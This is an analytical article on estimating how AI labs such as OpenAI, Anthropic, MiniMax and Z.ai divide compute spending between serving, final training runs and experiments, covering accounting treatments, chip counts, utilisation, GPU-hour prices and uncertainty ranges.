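A serving cost calculated from an accurate gross margin can still be wrong if the company records some serving costs outside cost of revenue. In the simplest case, a company might count the chips that serve free users as a marketing expense because those users bring in no revenue.

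Suppose a lab has $10 billion of revenue, a 60% gross margin and $12 billion of compute spending. The formula gives $4 billion for serving and $8 billion for R&D. If the lab spent $2 billion of the $12 billion on serving free users and booked it under marketing, its true R&D compute was $6 billion, and the formula overstated it by a third. How a company books the compute for free users matters more at OpenAI than at a lab that sells mainly to businesses.

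Sales through cloud partners are harder to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI have accounted for them differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, and Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models. Anthropic records these sales gross, which means it counts everything customers pay as its own revenue. It also pays for the chips and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded Microsoft's sales net, counting only its 20% share as revenue, and did not pay for the chips.

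Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of the gross margin when they sell access to its models. If a customer pays a partner $100 and the chips cost $30, the gross margin is $70 and the partner keeps about $35.

| Treatment | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin | Serving cost from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, with the partner's share in cost of revenue | $100 | $65 | 35% | $65 |
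| Gross, with the partner's share in another line | $100 | $30 | 70% | $30 |
| Net, with a 20% revenue share | $20 | $0 | 100% | $0 |

The compute used is worth $30 in every row, but the formula gives that figure only in the second. In the first row it counts the partner's fee as compute, and in the last it leaves out the compute because someone else paid for it.

These fees were small enough in 2025 to limit any error in the estimate of serving compute. Epoch AI's documentation puts them at $360 million, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. If they were part of the cost of revenue, the $2.7 billion estimate should fall to about $2.3 billion. Epoch AI infers that partners' sales of Claude came to roughly $1 billion that year and used about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

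The problem has since grown. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue now comes through the three cloud companies. An analyst who guesses wrongly about where Anthropic books its partners' fees could now misclassify billions of dollars a year.

OpenAI's R&D share is hard to compare with other labs' because Epoch AI's total for OpenAI leaves out the computing power Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. That computing power may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and adding it would lower R&D's share. If OpenAI split 100 chips evenly between R&D and serving customers, R&D would have 50%, and counting another 25 chips at Microsoft would reduce that to 40%.

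Leaving out the chips that partners use seems right when studying what limits research. Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control those chips, so it could not move them to research. For the same reason, some of the serving compute in Anthropic's accounts may not be competing with its experiments. The arrangement with Microsoft changed again in April 2026, when OpenAI stopped receiving any share of this revenue, so its revenue figures before and after that date are not directly comparable.

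### Dearer chips and leased chips

Anthropic's compute bill rose by 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue rose by 47%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its long-term contracts.

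The filing does not give the size of the premium on short-term chips. If they cost twice as much, the same computing power would have cost $2.5 billion under long contracts, and the quarter's whole bill would have been about $7.4 billion instead of $9.9 billion, a quarter less. If the premium was 50%, the bill would have been about $8.2 billion. Reading the 77% rise as growth in Anthropic's fleet therefore overestimates that growth, unless short-term chips made up as large a share of the second quarter's bill.

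It is also unclear whether to charge the premium to serving or R&D. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as buying this compute "during periods of high demand", which suggests that customers caused the expense. But chips go into a shared pool, so Anthropic could have used the new ones for customers, or moved customers onto older chips and given researchers the new ones. Charging the premium to serving makes sense under the rule of asking which lab would pay, because a lab without customers would not have needed chips so urgently.

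An analyst who applied the second quarter's margin to the third quarter's revenue would do the opposite. The second-quarter margin reflects less of the premium, so the extra cost would stay in the remainder after subtracting serving, and R&D compute would seem to jump just as customers were using more chips.

Leasing will distort the figures in the other direction. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat these leases more like an investment in equipment and spread the cost over time.

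Suppose a lab agrees to pay $10 billion over five years for some chips. If the deal counts as a cloud service, it adds $2 billion a year to the lab's compute expense. If it counts as a lease, accountants might treat $8 billion as the price of the chips and $2 billion as interest. The compute expense is then $1.6 billion a year, and the interest appears below operating profit. The reported compute expense is 20% lower, although the lab has the same chips and pays the same money. Interest is highest in the first year, when the lab owes the most, so more of the total cost falls in the early years of the lease.

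A loss measured before interest and depreciation, like the one Epoch AI used for 2025, would leave out both parts of the lease cost. Repeating that calculation for a lab with many leased chips could miss most of its compute spending. The effect on Anthropic's 2026 accounts should be limited because deliveries under one of its largest leasing deals, worth $63 billion, don't begin until 2027. Comparing 2026 with 2028 will require treating lease costs the same way in both years.

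### Labs without accounts of their own

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that publish accounts, but those accounts cover advertising, cloud services and much else. No margin method can work without a lab's own revenue and costs. Epoch AI therefore estimates chips directly, and reports the following fleets for December 2025:

| Lab | Estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
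|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The wide intervals for DeepMind and Meta come from uncertainty about how their parent companies divide chips among the labs, outside customers and other AI work. Epoch AI tries to exclude uses such as choosing which advertisements to show, but acknowledges that the boundary is imprecise. DeepMind's researchers may also work on Google's ordinary products.

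Where a lab's spending is known, it provides a check on the chip count. The conversion is:

number of chips = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours in a year)

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and that renting an H100 cost $1.95 an hour. At that price, a year's rental costs about $17,000, so the money would pay for about 209,000 H100s.

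For OpenAI, Epoch AI could compare this spending-based method with one based on the company's disclosed electrical power. The two nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million chips from spending and 1.74 million from power. They differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because a year's spending is only indirect evidence of how many chips OpenAI had at the end of that year.

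The two kinds of evidence conflict for Anthropic. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute during the year, and using the audited figure of $7.33 billion only raises that to 45%. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using more chips designed by Amazon and Google. OpenAI, which has an interest in how investors see its competitor, may also have gotten the capacity figure wrong.

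Chip counts like these test a lab's total compute but don't show how the lab divided it, since a chip draws about the same power whether it is running an experiment or serving customers.

### Calls for fuller disclosure

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask Anthropic to disclose more. Their first complaint is that the filing leaves out how much Anthropic pays each cloud company that invests in it, sells it compute and distributes its models, and how much revenue each one brings in. Anthropic also had not filed its contracts to buy compute from these companies. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that existing rules require a company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends.

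Strauss and O'Reilly also want figures on tokens, since Anthropic bills most of its usage by the token. The filing does not report how many tokens the company processed for customers, its revenue and costs per token, or how much of the compute under contract has arrived or is in use. Oil and gas producers have to report their output, average price and average production cost under common definitions, and Strauss and O'Reilly would apply similar rules to AI developers. They worry that investors cannot tell whether this capacity will earn a return.

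The regulator has already shown interest in compute contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, its staff asked SpaceX in May 2026 why it had not filed its agreement to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month. Confidentiality is an obstacle to further disclosure. SpaceX's accounts identify its largest customer only as "Customer B", and Broadcom had named Anthropic in a press release about a chip deal but called it "a customer" in a filing about the same deal.

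Token figures would also help to separate serving from R&D, because multiplying the tokens served by the cost per token gives the serving cost without needing a gross margin. The figures would have to be broken down by model, since Sacra lists prices of $10 per million tokens written by Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for its Fable 5.1. They should also include tokens served to free users, which a count of billed tokens would miss. Figures on idle capacity would show how much of the remaining compute expense paid for unused chips.

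A company could object that competitors would use its cost per token to work out how far it can cut prices. That objection is weaker if the company only has to split its compute spending into serving and R&D once a year. MiniMax and Z.ai have already published that split, even though they compete with much larger companies. The R&D figure would still combine experiments with final training runs, so an analyst would have to estimate what the final runs cost.

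## Estimating the cost of final training runs

An outside analyst can estimate the cost of a final training run by estimating its GPU-hours and multiplying by the price per GPU-hour. The analyst can estimate the GPU-hours from evidence about the chips (the cluster method) or from the number of operations the training required (the arithmetic method).

### The cluster method

The cluster method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run and the price:

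cost = chips × days × 24 × price per GPU-hour

Epoch AI based its cost estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run on the number of chips and the run's dates because it had better evidence for these than for the number of FLOP. It estimated the number of Nvidia H100 chips from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another analyst's figure. It thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

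| | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| GPU-hours, million | 86 | 185 | 396 |
| Cost, $ million | 130 | 390 | 1,190 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. It suits these ranges because an estimate of this kind is about as likely to be half the true value as double it. Using the ordinary average of the low and high values for each of the three inputs would give about $480 million instead of $390 million.

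The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty because all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges at once. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimated at around $500 million. That fits the $390 million estimate, although the same article uses an illustrative figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining.

A count of the chips at one site may not match the number used in the run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that the company trained across several. Counting only the chips at Goodyear could therefore miss some that were used in the run, and could include others that were used for something else that summer.

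### The arithmetic method

For many models, outsiders don't know how many chips the developer used, but they do know the model's size and how much text it trained on. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its model database works, gives a rule for turning these into FLOP:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should then count only that fraction. Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute 21-fold.

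The FLOP then convert into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The cost of a final training run is its total compute divided by the useful work one chip does in an hour, multiplied by the price of a GPU-hour. An H800 chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 25% utilisation it does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take 11.2 million GPU-hours and cost $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

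At half that utilisation, 12.5%, the same run would take twice as many GPU-hours and cost $45 million.

Epoch AI's guide gives a typical utilisation of 30% to 50% for large training runs. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% in their study of MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly. Moving from the geometric midpoint of the first range to that of the second raises the estimated cost by a factor of 1.7.

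A utilisation figure can also leave out much of the time a lab pays for. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection had 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days to pretrain Beam. The cluster did other work for 1.7 of those days, so pretraining took about 3.0 million GPU-hours. The arithmetic method gives 2.0 million at the run's steady utilisation of 21%, and 2.3 million at the 18% average that includes slow restarts.

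Interruptions probably explain most of the remaining gap. The team had to restart the run 103 times, and only 77% of the total time went into training steps that contributed to the final model. Across all 3.0 million GPU-hours, utilisation was about 14%, just below Denain and Wu's range. The arithmetic method therefore needs a utilisation figure for the entire period of the run, which developers seldom publish.

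Epoch AI prefers to estimate a model's FLOP by counting operations, because calculating FLOP from chips and days requires a guess about utilisation. For estimates of dollar cost, however, chips and days give the GPU-hours directly, while converting a FLOP count into a cost requires a utilisation figure. The cluster method is therefore better for estimating cost when there is good evidence on the chips and dates of a particular run, but if a developer has published only the model's size and training data, the arithmetic method is better.

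The FLOP count may be the least certain input. Epoch AI's database labels its entries "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value is probably within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively. For a speculative entry, choosing utilisation and price carefully does little to narrow the range of possible costs.

### Number precision

A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Most training uses 16-bit numbers, but some developers use 8-bit numbers for part of the work, which lets a chip run faster. Denain and Wu use the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second for every model except MiniMax-M2, for which they use 1,513 trillion because its developer reported 8-bit training.

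Using the 8-bit peak makes the cost estimate for M2 about a third lower than it would be with the 16-bit peak. The 8-bit figure may be too low, since chips of this generation usually do 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed. Using twice the 16-bit peak instead would cut the estimate by roughly another quarter.

Utilisation has to refer to the same peak speed as the rest of the calculation. A chip that does 300 trillion useful operations a second is running at 30% of the H800's 16-bit peak, but at 20% of the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use. Combining the 30% with the 8-bit peak would underestimate the run's cost by a third. The mistake is easy to make because developers often state utilisation against the 16-bit peak. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), for example, does so for every configuration it compares.

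### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs its own utilisation figure because much of the run is spent generating attempted answers. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) finds that this stage takes 70% to 80% of the time in typical post-training jobs. As *TIDE* (2026) explains, memory speed limits the stage, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle for much of it.

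Uneven answer lengths also waste time. Chips work most efficiently on many answers at once, but the short answers finish first, leaving only a few long ones. *JigsawRL* (2026) measured this with a small model on school mathematics problems and found that the chips were working on very few answers for more than half of the generation time. Chips also sit idle while a model waits for a result from an outside tool, such as a program.

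In one of *TIDE*'s tests, inefficient answer generation of this kind wasted 8.4% of the run's GPU-hours. That is too little to explain why utilisation is several times lower than in pretraining, so the memory limit is probably the main cause.

Denain and Wu's article gives a utilisation range for reinforcement learning of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail. The copy Epoch AI published on Substack also contains both ranges, and neither version explains the difference. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so the estimated cost of reinforcement learning is roughly three times as high with the appendix range.

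Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, with a tenth of that used for reinforcement learning. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, the remaining 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $20 million.

| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | Cost of reinforcement learning | Total cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (middle of the range in the text) | $5.6 million | $26 million | 22% |
| 3.2% (middle of the range in the appendix) | $17.8 million | $38 million | 47% |

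Until late 2024, the discrepancy would hardly have mattered, because most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. It matters much more for recent models. Reflection ran reinforcement learning for Beam on about 10,500 chips for around four weeks. That is roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice what pretraining used. About 80% of those chips were generating text at any time. Anyone using Denain and Wu's method on models like this should calculate the cost with both ranges.

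### The price of a GPU-hour

Denain and Wu use the same price range as the GPT-4.5 estimate, $1.50 to $3 an hour. SemiAnalysis, a chip-market research firm, gives a price history in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost between $2.15 and $2.50 an hour in the months when OpenAI was probably training GPT-4.5, so the range's $2.12 midpoint is close. From late 2024 to September 2025, the period of MiniMax's R&D spending in the study, most of these contracts cost between $1.50 and $2.10. The midpoint is therefore probably a little too high for MiniMax, if H800s cost about as much to rent as H100s.

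The range will need to change for later models. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the one-year contract price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by October 2026 completed rentals cost $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. Advertised prices are a poor guide to what labs pay because companies negotiate most large rentals privately, on long contracts. The estimate should also use the rate the lab was paying at the time of the training run, which may be years old if the lab has a long contract.

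For developers that own their chips, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much value the hardware loses during the run and adds the cost of electricity. The paper assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, partly because a rental price also covers the cloud company's other expenses and its profit.

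The difference is even larger if an analyst counts the full purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the value it lost during the run, plus electricity, came to only $40 million. For the residual method, the training cost has to be measured on the same basis as the R&D total. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips in 2024, so rental prices are the right choice for its models.

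### Which models to include

A lab's total for final training runs depends on which models the analyst counts. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI covers models released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. Epoch AI uses the arithmetic method for all of them except GPT-4.5. The table below converts Epoch AI's FLOP ranges into dollars at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. Where Epoch AI gives a percentage of a base model, the table applies that percentage to the base model's midpoint.

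| Model | Epoch AI's range | Cost, $ million | Midpoint, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 22–112 | 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴–10²⁵ FLOP | 2–22 | 7 |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP | 2–225 | 22 |
| Reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and others) | 1–30% of base models | 0.6–17 | 3 |
| Other versions of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o | 0.5–50 | 5 |

These midpoints add up to about $88 million. Adding GPT-4.5 brings the total to about $480 million, close to the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI reports. GPT-4.5 accounts for about four fifths of the total, so the error in its estimate affects the total more than the choice of minor variants does.

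The reasoning models are cheap in this table because Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built them by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini further. Counting o1 as a model trained from scratch would add GPT-4o's $50 million a second time. In Epoch AI's own database, the training compute listed for a model includes that of any base model it builds on. This correctly measures the total compute behind one model, but adding the entries together would count a shared base model several times.

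Epoch AI's cost estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, is the least certain in the table, with a range that spans a factor of 100. If the true cost is at the top of that range, Sora Turbo cost more than all of OpenAI's other models in the table combined. Companies often don't publish a video model's size or how much video it was trained on. Analysts can compare a language model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known, but video models have few such tests in common.

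MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 is a smaller example of the same problem. Denain and Wu estimate that its final training run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The $18 million is about 40% of their total for MiniMax's 2025 models, so the other models cost about $27 million. If that $27 million stays fixed, MiniMax's total ranges from $32 million to $78 million across Hailuo 02's interval.

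Denain and Wu support their estimate by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and that companies tend to spend more on training models that matter more commercially. This check is useful but weak. Hailuo 02 would account for 16% of the company's training spending if it cost $5 million, and 65% if it cost $51 million. Hailuo's share of revenue makes both extremes look less likely, but companies often invest heavily in a model before it earns much, and a popular model can be cheap to train.

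### Combining the uncertainties

Several uncertain inputs affect each estimate, and multiplying all the low values or all the high values together gives a range that is too wide. Denain and Wu use a Monte Carlo simulation instead, which repeats the calculation many times with random inputs:

1. Draw a utilisation and a price at random from their ranges, with values near the middle more likely than values near the ends.
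2. For models with unknown training compute, draw a FLOP count as well.
3. Calculate the cost of every model and add up the costs.
4. Repeat this 50,000 times and sort the totals. The middle one is the median estimate, and the middle 90% of the totals give the 90% interval.

Denain and Wu set the ends of the utilisation and price ranges at the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value), so a fifth of the draws for each input fall outside its range. Drawing the three GPT-4.5 inputs independently in the same way gives a 90% interval of about $170 million to $900 million around the $390 million midpoint. That is narrower than the table's range of $130 million to $1,190 million for the cluster method, even though the draws can fall outside the input ranges.

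In each round, Denain and Wu apply one utilisation and one price to every model, except that reinforcement learning has its own utilisation range. They reason that market conditions and the period affect all the models alike. An error in the chip price therefore raises or lowers all the costs together. If they drew separate values for each model, a high price for one would tend to cancel a low price for another, and the total would look much more certain than it is.

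Suppose a lab released ten models that each cost $10 million at the midpoints, and only utilisation and price are uncertain. With Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining, the total would have these 90% intervals:

| Method of drawing | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|
| One utilisation and one price for all ten models | $50–202 million |
| One price for all, a separate utilisation for each | $65–169 million |
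| A separate utilisation and price for each | $86–137 million |

The interval with shared draws is three times as wide as the one with separate draws. A shared price seems right for a lab that rents its chips in one market over one year. A shared utilisation is harder to defend, because utilisation also depends on the model and the type of training. In a later stage of Beam's training, utilisation fell from 13.7% to 7.7% when the team extended the text length from about 32,000 tokens to about 512,000. Part of that fall may come from the team's count of operations, which leaves out some work that grows with text length. The right width for a typical lab is therefore probably between those in the first two rows, and Denain and Wu's intervals may be somewhat too wide in this respect.

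The simulation cannot correct a wrong input range. If reinforcement learning runs at 3% utilisation and the analyst draws from 5% to 20%, more draws only make the wrong estimate more precise. The 90% interval also does not cover errors in the list of models, such as the cost of a model that the analyst left out or counted twice.

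## Subtracting final runs to find experiment compute

The residual method estimates experiment compute by subtracting the cost of final training runs from total R&D compute spending. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI estimated R&D compute at about $5 billion and final runs at about $0.5 billion, which leaves about $4.5 billion for experiments.

### Where the $5 billion comes from

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors financial documents that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, using projections for the last quarter of the year. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* gives $3 billion for training and $2 billion for inference from the documents, which matches the first two figures after rounding.

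The $1 billion for research is only one year's share of the cost, because OpenAI had amortised it, or spread it in its accounts, over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, so it doubled the $1 billion to $2 billion, then added the $3 billion for training.

OpenAI has not published the number of years. The table shows how much it matters, with final runs fixed at $480 million:

| Years of amortisation | Research compute bought in 2024 | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Left for experiments |
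|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $1 billion | $4 billion | 12% | $3.5 billion |
| Two | $2 billion | $5 billion | 10% | $4.5 billion |
| Three | $3 billion | $6 billion | 8% | $5.5 billion |

The assumption hardly changes final runs' share, so it doesn't affect whether they dominate. But it changes the amount left for experiments by $2 billion, which matters much more when comparing experiment compute with researchers' pay.

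Doubling the $1 billion also assumes that none of it came from purchases in 2023. On a two-year schedule, OpenAI would record in 2024 half of the research compute it bought that year and half of what it bought in 2023. If it bought half as much in 2023 as in 2024, its 2024 purchases were $1.33 billion and R&D compute was $4.33 billion. If it bought the same amount in both years, R&D compute was $4 billion. On a two-year schedule, R&D compute was therefore at most $5 billion.

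### A check against the audited accounts

Epoch AI could only roughly check these numbers when it made the estimate. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion and the company was losing a lot of money, so total compute spending of more than $6 billion was believable. Inference spending of $1.8 billion implied a margin of about 50%, which also seemed plausible.

Better evidence arrived in 2026, when Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported from the audited accounts that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024, including staff and all other costs. If the accounts record research compute in the year OpenAI used it, R&D compute cannot have exceeded that amount. That would rule out an amortisation period of five years, which would require $8 billion. If Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of final runs is also right, those runs took at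 least 6% of R&D compute.

Subtracting $5 billion of compute from the R&D expense leaves $2.8 billion for everything else. TheWrap reports that OpenAI projected only $700 million for salaries in 2024. Share-based pay and purchased data could easily account for the other $2.1 billion, but some of it could also be compute that the $5 billion misses. The audited figure therefore gives no reason to think $5 billion is too high, but it can't confirm that number either.

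The figures for inference are less consistent. The audited cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, well above the $1.8 billion for inference in the investor documents, though it may include costs other than chips. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a leaked figure from Zitron of $3.77 billion for inference in 2024. That exceeds the cost of revenue by $1.12 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's entire sales and marketing expense, so even if OpenAI booked the cost of serving free users under marketing, that could not explain the whole gap. The leaked figure may include inference that OpenAI did for its own research, or it may be wrong.

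A higher inference figure would not necessarily lower the R&D compute estimate, because the investor documents listed the two separately. In the worst case for Epoch AI's estimate, total compute was $6.8 billion and $3.77 billion of that went to inference. R&D compute would then be about $3 billion, and final runs would be 16% of it.

### What is left besides experiments

The $4.5 billion includes all R&D spending that Epoch AI did not assign to a released model's final run. Much of this is experiment compute, but some of it is not:

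- Synthetic data for released models is missing from the estimated cost of final runs.
- Some runs in 2024 may have been for models that OpenAI released after March 2025. These were final runs, although nobody outside the company could have known it at the time.
- Some idle chips may have been reserved for a final run.
- Any error in the other terms ends up here too, including a wrong amortisation period, a missed model or an underestimate of GPT-4.5's cluster.

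An error in the cost of final runs has relatively little effect on the estimate of experiment compute when those runs are a small part of the total. If OpenAI's final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI thought, experiment compute falls from $4.5 billion to $4.0 billion, or 11%. An error in R&D compute changes the estimate by the full amount of the error. Learning OpenAI's amortisation schedule would therefore improve the estimate of absolute experiment compute more than counting the GPUs in Arizona more precisely.

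### Did most of the compute go to experiments?

There is strong evidence that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to something other than the final runs of released models. For this to be false, those runs would need to have cost more than $2.5 billion, about five times Epoch AI's estimate. Adding up the high end of Epoch AI's range for every model, at typical chip prices and utilisation, gives only about $1.6 billion. Epoch AI's result is weaker support for the broader claim that most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments.

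OpenAI's own labels, however, seem to show that experiments were the smaller part, if one takes "training" to mean final runs. The company put $3 billion of the $5 billion, or 60%, under training. According to The Decoder, its financial documents also projected $10 billion for training and $5 billion for research in 2026.

But the models OpenAI released account for only about a sixth of that $3 billion. Either "training" also covers large trial runs and abandoned models, or Epoch AI missed final runs costing about $2.5 billion. The first explanation is much more likely, since a missing run of that size would have cost about six times as much as GPT-4.5's. However, this is an inference from the costs of individual models.

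The inference that the remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments is weaker. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in total, so experiments took more than half only if they cost more than $3.4 billion. They would fall short of that if a quarter of the $4.5 billion went to other things. In a forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean guessed that synthetic data took 20% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, or about $1.4 billion. If all of that data went into released models, experiments took less than half of the total. Dean's percentage is only a guess, but no better public figure contradicts it.

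There is more margin for error when counting only R&D compute. Experiments would still be the majority of it unless about $2 billion, or 45%, of what is left after subtracting final runs was spent on something else.

### The lag between spending and release

A lab pays for a final run months before it releases the model. Epoch AI therefore set its release window one quarter later than the spending year, a shift it calls a rough heuristic.

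The assumed lag between training and release matters a lot for OpenAI because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of its spending on final runs. OpenAI probably trained the model in mid-2024 but released it in February 2025. Without the lag, the estimate would exclude GPT-4.5, leaving final runs of about $90 million, or less than 2% of R&D compute. The lag clearly improves the estimate, since OpenAI paid for the run in 2024. But a single release near the edge of the window can greatly change the share of a lab's R&D compute attributed to final runs.

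A wrong lag also causes a steadier error when spending grows quickly. Suppose a lab always spends 10% of its R&D compute on final runs and releases each model three quarters after paying for it. An analyst who assumes a lag of one quarter will compare this year's R&D spending with final runs that the lab paid for half a year earlier, when its whole budget was smaller, and will therefore estimate the final runs' share at less than 10%.

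If spending grows by a factor G each year and the true lag is L quarters, then:

measured share = true share × G^((1 − L)/4)

The formula assumes smooth growth and frequent releases. For a true share of 10%, it gives:

| Yearly growth in R&D compute | No lag | One quarter | Two quarters | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 10.9% | 10% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 1.8-fold | 11.6% | 10% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
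| 2.7-fold | 12.8% | 10% | 7.8% | 6.1% |

MiniMax's R&D compute grew about 1.4-fold between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. OpenAI expected its R&D compute to grow about 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. The last row matches the growth in Anthropic's total compute spending, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, according to press figures that Epoch AI collected. Labs often test and post-train a model for months after pretraining, so a lag longer than one quarter seems more likely than a shorter one. A longer lag would make the published shares somewhat too low, but even in the bottom right corner of the table the correction is less than a factor of two.

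### MiniMax and Z.ai

Data from one company in one year is weak evidence for how AI labs in general use their compute. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation in March 2026 for MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated the cost of each company's released models and compared the total with a year of spending, again with a lag of one quarter.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
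| Models released | End of March 2024–end of March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
| R&D compute as stated | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Remainder | 90.4% | 77.4% | 87.7% |

Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. They spell out only one interval, for MiniMax without its Hailuo video models, where the share is 12.2% and the 90% interval is 6.4% to 23.5%, or about half to double the central value. If the same half-to-double range applies to the headline shares, OpenAI's is between 5% and 19%, Z.ai's between 6% and 25%, and MiniMax's between 11% and 45%. Final runs would then be a minority at all three companies, though the top of MiniMax's range is close to half.

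The remainder means much the same thing at MiniMax as at OpenAI. MiniMax's R&D cloud costs combine "foundational model training, architectural experimentation, large-scale evaluation, and early-stage prototyping" in one line. The prospectus therefore shows how much compute went to R&D, but outsiders have to estimate the split between final runs and experiments.

### Which twelve months?

The $141 million for MiniMax does not belong to the period that Denain and Wu give for it. MiniMax reported these cloud costs for training and other R&D:

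| Period | $ million |
|---|---|
| January–September 2024 | 103.1 |
| All of 2024 | 140.6 |
| January–September 2025 | 142.4 |

The last quarter of 2024 therefore cost $37.5 million, and the twelve months from October 2024 to September 2025 cost $179.9 million. The $141 million figure is for calendar 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending correctly gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. These two periods do not overlap, so the difference between the figures is not due to rounding.

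Denain and Wu's 22.6% share for MiniMax's final runs is probably right, but the $141 million total they give beside it is wrong. The correct total is about $180 million, and their other numbers suggest that they divided by that. They put the Hailuo 02 video model at $18 million, "about 40%" of all of MiniMax's final runs. A share of 22.6% of $180 million is $41 million, and Hailuo 02 would be 44% of that. If they had divided by $141 million, final runs would have cost $32 million and Hailuo 02 would be 56% of them. Correcting the total would then lower MiniMax's share to 17.7%.

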